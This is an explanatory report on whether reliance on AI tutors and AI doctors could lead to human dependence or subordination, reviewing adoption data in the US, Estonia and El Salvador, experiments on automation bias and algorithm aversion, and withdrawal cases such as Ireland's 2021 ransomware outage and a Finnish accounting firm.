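# Whether humans could become dependent on, or subordinate to, AI tutors and AI doctors

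## What AI tutors and AI doctors do today, and why people worry

An AI (artificial intelligence) tutor is a system that explains, sets or corrects work for a learner, with or without a teacher's supervision. An AI doctor is a system that advises on or decides a diagnosis or treatment, for a clinician or directly for a patient. Most current examples run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

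By late 2026 more than half of American doctors used AI every day, and Estonia and El Salvador had brought AI tutors into state schools as national policy. Some fear that people will come to trust these systems, then need them, then lose the skill to check them, and eventually become subordinate to them.

### Three levels of role

The danger depends partly on how much an AI system does without a person. At the lowest level, the AI assists a professional, who still does the job. A doctor types a question about a drug into OpenEvidence, an American chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical journals, reads the answer and decides what to prescribe. In schools, the equivalent is a teacher with a chatbot account. From August 2025, every upper secondary teacher in Estonia had free access to premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to *AI Leap*, Apolitical's case study of the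 national programme of that name.

At a higher level of automation, the AI does the task and a professional reviews the result. Documentation software drafts the record of a consultation, and the doctor corrects and signs it. In El Salvador, AI tutors teach pupils directly, but teachers work alongside the tutors and schools test pupils continuously (El Salvador in English, *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*, 2026).

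At the highest level, the AI acts alone. A pupil at home asks ChatGPT for an essay, or a patient types in a list of symptoms, and no teacher or doctor sees the answer. Officially approved versions are rare, though state-approved pilots in Utah let AI systems renew some prescriptions, and issue a few new ones, without a doctor's visit. The levels are not sharply separated, because a doctor who signs every AI draft without reading it is letting the AI act alone, whatever the official arrangement.

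### How far use had spread by late 2026

The firmest figures on doctors come from records of what they typed rather than from surveys. A study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, followed 952,008 American clinicians on OpenEvidence, of whom 556,200 were physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Jena contrasted this with electronic health records, which American doctors adopted slowly, and in earnest only after government regulation. About 90% of OpenEvidence users returned from one month to the next, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary on the French-language site iamedicale.org, so most were using it regularly rather than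 just trying it out.

A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. *OpenEvidence* points out that most published tests of medical AI measure diagnosis or exam questions, so little is known about how reliable these tools are in their main use. The share of questions about fields other than the asker's own, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot, ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that the heaviest users, relative to their share of the workforce, were physicians within ten years of graduation, followed by doctors still in training. The study did not check whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors came from OpenEvidence itself, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the platform.

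The company gave a higher figure in May 2026, when it told NBC News that about 650,000 American physicians, two-thirds of the total, used the chatbot, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The *JAMA* study ran a month longer but covered 556,200, or about 57% of the same total. The true share could be higher if the researchers left some users out, but 57% is still a majority of the profession using one product.

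Surveys cover all kinds of AI and rely on what doctors say about themselves. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026 and found that more than 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023 (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). Most of that use was documentation and summarising, though nearly 40% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. By November, more than half of physicians told Doximity, an online network for doctors, that they used AI daily (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026). The medical publisher Wolters Kluwer found nearly the same figure, 52%, and reported that the share of doctors using AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38%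 in 2026 (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*). Both companies sell to doctors and have some interest in reporting rapid growth, but their figures agree with each other and fit the OpenEvidence records.

The figures for patients are rougher. When OpenAI announced a health version of its chatbot in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health or wellness questions each week. Those questions range from diet tips to chest pain. Most physicians in the AMA's survey assumed that their patients were doing this, and most thought it acceptable within limits.

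In Estonia, pupils took up AI before many of their teachers did. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports a study which found that 90% of upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning in early 2024, while 47% of teachers had still never used it in their work ten months later. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 800 teachers, 95% had taken up AI at work, but they were all in a programme about AI, so the figure for all Estonian teachers is probably lower.

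Estonia is trying to steer this use through a programme called AI Leap, which covers all 154 of its upper secondary schools and about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. The main tool is an app built on ChatGPT and designed to avoid giving pupils the answers. If a pupil requests an essay on Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes a polished one, whereas the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes, and the developers keep testing the app against them. Pupils gained access in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow AI applications in formal teaching.

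Take-up was modest at first. Apolitical reports that 7,700 pupils had activated accounts by March and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of the pupils eligible. By comparison, about 85% of Estonian high-school pupils were already using language models weekly in 2024, according to research that the programme's head, Ivo Visak, cited to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian institute for digital government. In May the education minister put the app's users at about half of the 20,000, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). The programme reached vocational and basic schools in September, but basic-school pupils do not yet get the app, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Worries about Estonian teenagers therefore apply first to the commercial chatbots, which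 they took up without any programme. It is not yet known whether the app improves learning, and the University of Tartu is testing this in a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI.

El Salvador's plan is larger. In December 2025, xAI (2025), which makes the chatbot Grok, announced that it would bring AI tutoring to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. The programme started in 171 schools and had reached more than 1,000 by September 2026, according to El Salvador in English's *Bukele* (2026). In June 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA comparisons of 15-year-olds, tested 1,198 pupils from the pilot schools. Their results were similar to the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden.

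That result is striking for a poor country, but it is weak evidence about AI tutors. The pupils who sat the test were volunteers, as Bitcoin News reports, and volunteers tend to be better students. The World Bank, which supports the reform, warned that the findings do not represent the whole school system. President Nayib Bukele said that the AI tutors should not get all the credit, since the pilot schools also changed their teaching materials, testing and support for teachers. In Peru, a smaller effort that pairs an AI maths tutor with a career coach had reached 85 public schools and about 4,500 final-year pupils in Lima by mid-2026, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026).

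### What draws people in

OpenEvidence is free for doctors and makes its money from drug and device companies' advertising, which is odd for a tool that gives advice on treatment. Basic versions of the big chatbots are also free for families, while private tutors charge by the hour.

Access is another reason to use AI tutors and AI doctors. The WHO expects the world to be short of 11 million health workers by 2030, and UNESCO estimates that schools will need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by then. Where patients wait weeks for an appointment, or one teacher has fifty children, the alternative to an AI doctor or AI tutor is often no doctor or tutor at all. The high share of OpenEvidence questions from outside the clinician's own field suggests that clinicians, too, do not always have the right specialist available.

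Accuracy has also become a reason to use AI in medicine. In a study published in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO did far better than physicians on hard simulated cases. Governments also have their own motives. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026), a critical account, describes AI in public services as part of how the Bukele government promotes itself.

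The best-known forecast that AI will take over much of this work also centres on shortage. In February 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that great doctors and great teachers are rare, and that AI would make good medical advice and good tutoring free and commonplace within a decade. When Fallon asked whether we would still need humans, Gates said we wouldn't for most things. His forecast about price is well on its way to coming true, but the forecast that AI will replace people has a poor record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists ten years later.

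### How far people trust these systems

Americans are less comfortable with doctors using AI than the adoption figures would suggest. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four is comfortable with it. Many of the rest will have a doctor who uses it anyway. The paper also reports that opinion may not split along the usual lines.

Doctors themselves are more positive about AI. Over three-quarters in the AMA's survey said that it gives them an advantage in caring for patients, though 40% were as concerned as they were excited. 88% were concerned about loss of skill, including those who were only "mildly" concerned. This concern was more pronounced among doctors with less than ten years in practice, the group that relies on OpenEvidence most. Doctors also trust AI less in their patients' hands than in their own, and nearly half would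 never want a patient to use it to interpret a scan or a pathology result.

The evidence on trust is thinner in education. When AI Leap gathered 950 Estonian pupils for discussions in spring 2026, the point they made most often was that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates (Õpetajate Leht, *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid*, 2026). In January 2026, after a year's study, researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, concluded that on the current course the potential risks of generative AI to students outweigh the benefits. Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026) adds that it is not too late to change course.

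### The terms, and the feared chain

Reliance, dependence and control are different conditions, and someone can be in one without being in the others. People who argue about AI tutors and AI doctors often use the words as if they described the same complaint.

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output. People may rely on a system as much as its accuracy warrants, or too much or too little. *Dependence* is reliance that a person or a society could not give up without serious loss. A doctor who asks the chatbot OpenEvidence about a dose, but could find it in a reference book in five minutes, relies on the chatbot without depending on it.

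*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a system now does the task. A trainee who never learned the skill is a separate case. *Human oversight* is a person's real ability to notice a system's error and to correct or stop it. Someone who signs off on an answer without being able to tell whether it is good is not exercising oversight. *Subordination* is a lasting position in which another party ranks above a person and makes decisions for them that they cannot effectively contest.

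With these terms the fear becomes a chain of five steps:

1. **Trust.** People find that AI tutors and AI doctors are usually right, and stop checking what they are told.
2. **Dependence.** Schools, clinics and families arrange themselves around the systems until giving them up would do serious harm.
3. **Loss of skill.** Doctors and teachers get worse at tasks they no longer do, and their students never become good at them.
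4. **Loss of oversight.** People without the skill cannot recognise the systems' mistakes, so human approval becomes a formality.
5. **Subordination.** The systems, or whoever owns them, make the decisions that matter, and people have no effective way to contest them, a condition that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others have compared with that of pets.

Each step sounds plausible if you accept the one before, which is a reason to be careful with the whole argument. Each also needs a different kind of evidence. To learn whether people trust AI too much, researchers have to give them wrong advice and count how many follow it. Dependence shows when the service becomes unavailable. Testing for lost skill requires having people work without the AI after a period of using it, and testing oversight requires checking whether reviewers catch errors. Subordination is about who holds power over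 whom, which no clinical trial or school test can measure.

The adoption figures don't show whether people will become dependent on AI or subordinate to it, but they complicate the idea that dependence begins with trust. Americans are getting care from doctors who use AI, even though most Americans say they are uncomfortable with it. A patient can end up relying on a system that someone else chose and that the patient never came to trust.

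## Following a machine's advice when it is wrong

Trust in an AI doctor or tutor is well placed when it matches how often the system is right. Accuracy can vary by type of question, so a chatbot may deserve a lot of trust on drug doses and very little on rashes. The ideal user would also tell good answers from bad ones in each case. Each piece of advice has four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the user can follow or reject it.

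| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Well-placed reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Well-placed doubt |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on over-reliance and zero on under-reliance, while someone who rejects everything scores the reverse. A person can also do badly on both.

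Neither rate measures harm. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 cases in 100 right, and an AI system gets 95 right. If the doctor copies every answer from the system, the over-reliance rate is as high as it can be, but the number of mistakes falls from 20 to 5. Over-reliance does the most damage when the system is often wrong, or is wrong about the cases that matter most.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis has not necessarily followed it, because the same case may lead both to the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant on screen and some without. When the assistant was not on screen, it still ran in the background, so the researchers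 could count how often doctors reached its wrong diagnoses on their own.

When the AI assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 56% of the time if they could see its answer and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the apparent over-reliance may therefore be due to hard cases. Seeing the answer might have caused the 17-point difference, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of cases with the assistant and 62% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

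### False prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice, or the absence of an alert, over contradictory evidence. As Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a false prompt (for example, by treating a disease that the software wrongly reported), and errors of omission, in which they miss something because no prompt came.

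Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from software in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

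In the best-known experiment on false prompts, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

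| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, beginners and veterans did almost equally well. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the veterans got fewer than half of the images right. The 11 beginners had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

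The gap is large, but it doesn't measure AI's effect in a hospital. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided readings, so part of the gap is the help that right suggestions gave. The fake system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is far more than a product in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment does show that wrong suggestions can mislead even radiologists with long experience.

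Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no false prompt. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking cameras to study them in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the product missed and 14 normal cases that it wrongly marked.

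On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The readers also searched slightly less, with the cameras recording 0.44 eye fixations per second, down from 0.47. That change is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

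False marks, however, did no harm. On the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39%, up from 21% when they worked alone. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three areas of a normal breast but gave them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could not be reassured this way because they saw only a suggested grade.

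*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports several limits of the study. The readers had little experience with AI support, all used the same company's software, and always read unaided first, and the AI was wrong on nearly half of the cases. Because readers may dismiss false marks anyway, the researchers want vendors to focus on reducing the number of cancers their software misses, but without adding marks. Cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

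### Whether inflated error rates exaggerate the problem

One objection to both mammography experiments is that real systems are wrong much less often. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez summarises, reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with two human readers and no AI. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. If the Swedish radiologists did overlook cancers because the software had not flagged them, the extra cancers found with its help outnumbered them.

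But a low error rate can also make people less watchful. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) describes a study outside healthcare in which high reliability and long use of a system raised people's trust and lowered their performance. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, raised the concern in an editorial on the eye-tracking study that radiologists who are used to good results may not notice when a software update makes the system worse. Laboratory studies with many planted errors may therefore overstate how often doctors are misled and understate how easily they miss a rare error.

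### Written advice and the effect of training

A language model gives a conclusion in fluent prose instead of a mark on an image, and checking a conclusion can take as much work as reaching it. In mid-2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

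Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

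The trial shows that a 20-hour course in AI is not enough by itself to protect physicians from flawed advice. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians who received flawed advice would have done better with none.

A larger experiment did measure people's unaided skill first. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. After a round without help, they made 1,338 decisions with an AI recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the recommendation was right than when it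 was wrong. At those odds, a person who is right half the time with wrong advice would be right about 91% of the time with right advice. Whether the recommendation was right had a larger effect than any personal characteristic that the researchers measured, including experience and qualifications.

Overall, the AI had no clear effect on accuracy because the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly offset. That balance depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the 2024 report on the same wound task, which covered 210 people, the researchers made half of the recommendations wrong and did not warn participants about possible errors. Any useful product would be right far more often. The task was also narrow, and participants had a photograph instead of a patient.

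Knowing the subject helped people reject wrong advice. In the 2024 analysis, staff with certified wound-care training agreed with wrong recommendations 29% of the time, compared with 46% for staff without it. So the people who most need the advice are also the worst at spotting when it is bad. In the 2026 analysis, how much people said they trusted AI had no significant effect on their accuracy. In the 2024 analysis, however, people who saw more benefit in the system agreed with its errors somewhat more often.

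Other experiments compared the same people's answers before and after they saw the advice, and the harm from wrong advice varied considerably. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners assessing skin lesions, wrong advice from a fictitious AI cut correct diagnoses by 24 points, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

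### Patients and learners

A patient has much less to check an answer against. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a service where doctors answer the public's questions, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed a selection of the doctors' and the model's answers to 300 people without medical expertise, in three experiments.

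Participants who tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time, though they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. They were also about as inclined to act on the AI answers, including by seeking medical care they did not need.

The "low accuracy" category is loose. Physicians could rate an answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and an answer went into the low group even if most of them chose "maybe accurate". The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some rambling, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. So the study is good evidence that laypeople can't pick out the weak answers, but weaker evidence that they prefer a machine to a doctor. Participants also trusted the accurate AI answers more when the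 researchers attributed them to a doctor.

People can also fail to benefit from a system that is usually right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain ten medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the group without them. The researchers traced much of this gap to the conversation between user and chatbot. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

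There is less evidence about AI tutors. Even in medical education, research on automation bias among early-stage students is limited, according to *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which piloted a lecture and a chatbot exercise for second-year students. But pupils are beginners, and beginners fared worst in most of these experiments. In the radiography study, wrong feedback lowered students' performance by 9.6 points, twice the average for all participants. A 15-year-old is probably no better at catching a tutor's mistake in algebra than a trainee radiographer is at catching a mistake in an X-ray, but this is a guess based on related evidence.

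### Whether machines are special

In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled part of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about as much under either label. Much of the worry about automation bias assumes that people defer to machines more than they do to each other, but this experiment found little difference.

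This suggests that the problem comes from taking advice under uncertainty, whether a person or a machine gives it. But a flaw in a chatbot that more than half of American physicians use can mislead thousands of them in the same way, far more than would ask a mistaken colleague.

People also distrust and override good advice because it comes from a machine, even when they know the machine is more accurate. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Roughly three-quarters of the studies on the subject have found it, according to Medical Economics, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more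 likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it, probably out of distrust or confusion.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how often clinicians can be wrong when they reject a good system's advice. Clinicians examined images of the ear, made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 79% of those cases and were then correct 96% of the time. When they rejected it, they were correct only 32% of the time. Across all assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and introduced 46 new ones. Wrong advice can't explain most of the new errors, because in 33 of the 46 the clinician and the AI had initially agreed on the correct diagnosis.

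Professors in that study accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, while residents accepted it 80% of the time or more. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were also the least swayed by advice, which helped them because the advice was wrong. Expertise seems to move people from over-reliance towards under-reliance, and which is worse depends on how good the system is. The same doctor can do both on the same day, so the existence of algorithm aversion doesn't refute automation bias.

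### Evidence from working clinics

Nearly all of these experiments used test cases. Studies with real patients have found less sign of deference, but they were also less able to detect it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or saw the specialist directly. The chatbot took the patient's history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone.

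If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, their notes on patients who had used it should have differed from their notes on patients who had not. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, from history-taking to treatment plans. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

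The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in two-thirds of the cases that the researchers compared. The two clearly conflicted in only a few per cent, and the specialist's notes were blank in most of the rest. Over-reliance can only show up when the advice is wrong, and this test did not single out those cases. Doctors could have adopted many correct suggestions, and a few bad ones, without their notes becoming recognisably different as a group, so the test does not rule out over-reliance. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, so they were reading them.

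*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where half of the clinical officers had a language model in their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Independent reviewers found no sign that the AI had caused harm. The trial is evidence against the idea that language models are now misleading clinicians on a large scale, but it could have missed occasional serious errors because failures were rare and follow-up was short.

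### Whether explanations help

Having the system explain its answers, the usual proposal for correcting over-reliance, is meant to help users catch faulty reasoning, but it may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and they need not reflect how the system reached its answer. HealthDay reported that systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy in an experiment at the University of Michigan involving patients with acute respiratory failure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment as evidence that explanations do not reliably counter automation bias and can sometimes raise trust in wrong advice.

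The form of an AI's explanation can affect how accurately doctors diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12 percentage points higher than the unaided group. The other two formats did not significantly improve scores.

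The ranked list encouraged over-reliance the most, even though doctors learn to think in such lists and seeing alternatives might be expected to keep them open-minded. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases when they saw a diagnosis alone.

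For step-by-step reasoning it was 30%, no better than for the bare diagnosis, so the reasoning does not seem to have made radiologists much better at rejecting wrong answers. Its advantage may come partly from GPT-4 being right more often in that format, in 80% of cases against 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the top of the list. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though that left fewer cases in which an explanation could make a difference.

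Visual explanations have shown more promise in a small test. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately misleading AI advice. Automation bias occurred in 36% of the misleading cases without an explanation and in about 17% when the software highlighted the areas behind its judgement. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see whether anything is there. This fits a pattern Liu and colleagues describe, in which people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Explanations probably help to the extent that they make checking easier, so a page of confident prose may not help.

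Warnings are another option. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. However, the traffic light was itself automated advice, based on the average of three other language models' ratings, so an error that all three missed could still get a green light.

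## What makes reliance into dependence

How dependent someone is on an AI tutor or an AI doctor depends on how much losing it would hurt them. The obvious test is to imagine that the system disappears tomorrow and ask what people would lose, how quickly they could replace it, and what else they could rely on in the meantime. Frequent use alone does not make someone dependent. Most people check the weather forecast far more often than they call an ambulance, but they could more easily do without the forecast.

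### The withdrawal test in four cases

A patient who checks a rash with a chatbot would lose very little if it became unavailable, because a pharmacist, a doctor or a rival chatbot could answer the same question, often on the same day. If the chatbot is bad at rashes, the patient may be over-relying on it, but that is a different problem from dependence. Dependence would begin if the patient gave up a place with a family doctor because the chatbot seemed good enough, and then could not get the place back.

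If a village's only clinician were an AI, withdrawing it would end the village's medical advice at once. The nearest clinic might be a day's journey away, and training a nurse takes years. By this test the village is about as dependent as it could be, yet the AI may have done it nothing but good, because there was no clinician there before. Withdrawal would return the village to where it started. It would leave the village worse off than before if the AI had displaced other care, for instance if the health ministry had stopped sending a visiting nurse. The loss on the day of withdrawal therefore shows how much people depend on a system, but judging whether they were wrong to adopt it also requires a comparison with what they had before.

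If a pupil cannot start an essay without help, the immediate loss is one late essay, but the time she needs to recover matters more. If she used to write her own openings, a few weeks of practice might bring the skill back. If she never learned, she has to start from the beginning, years after her classmates did. Researchers have run experiments that take AI away from learners partly to distinguish lost skills from skills that were never learned. The pupil may also be wrong that she can't start an essay, since a pupil who hates doing it can easily believe she is unable to.

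Hospitals have lost computer systems they relied on, though not AI doctors. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its IT systems across the country. Staff went back to pen and paper. Emergency departments stayed open, but hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments, and full restoration took about four months. Education had a much milder disruption in October 2025, when a fault at Amazon's cloud service took down Canvas, a widely used coursework platform, for much of a day. Teachers could still teach, but students could not get at their readings or hand in work.

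Clinicians in Ireland could fall back on paper because they still knew how to practise medicine. They had lost records, test results and a way to share information. Paper forms could not replace an AI system that reads scans, so a hospital that lost one would need radiologists who could still read scans.

### Individual, professional and societal dependence

A person is dependent on an AI system when they would suffer serious loss without it, regardless of what happened to anyone else. A profession is dependent when its members can no longer do some part of their job without the system. A society is dependent when its institutions have planned their staffing, training and budgets on the assumption that the system will be available, so that withdrawing it would hurt even people who never used it.

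A society can become dependent without any individual losing a skill. The history-taking chatbot in the western China trial saved specialists time on work they could have done themselves. But if a hospital filled the saved time with extra patients and hired fewer specialists for several years, it could not drop the chatbot without causing long queues. Societal dependence matters most for gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions need them less.

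### The accountants who lost their software

One of the few detailed studies of an actual withdrawal of automation comes from accounting, though the software was not AI in the modern sense. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants used a program to manage fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. These lose value over time, and Finnish companies can record that loss differently in their accounts and their tax returns, so someone has to track the difference from year to year. The program did this automatically and produced a completed tax form.

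In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do the job. The accountants had asked for features to be carried over, but they could not list them all because they did not know everything the old program did. Managers considered the function that allocated differences in depreciation a luxury and left it out. The accountants took about a year to notice that nobody was doing the allocations. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, the lead researcher, told Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the change caused major issues for clients.

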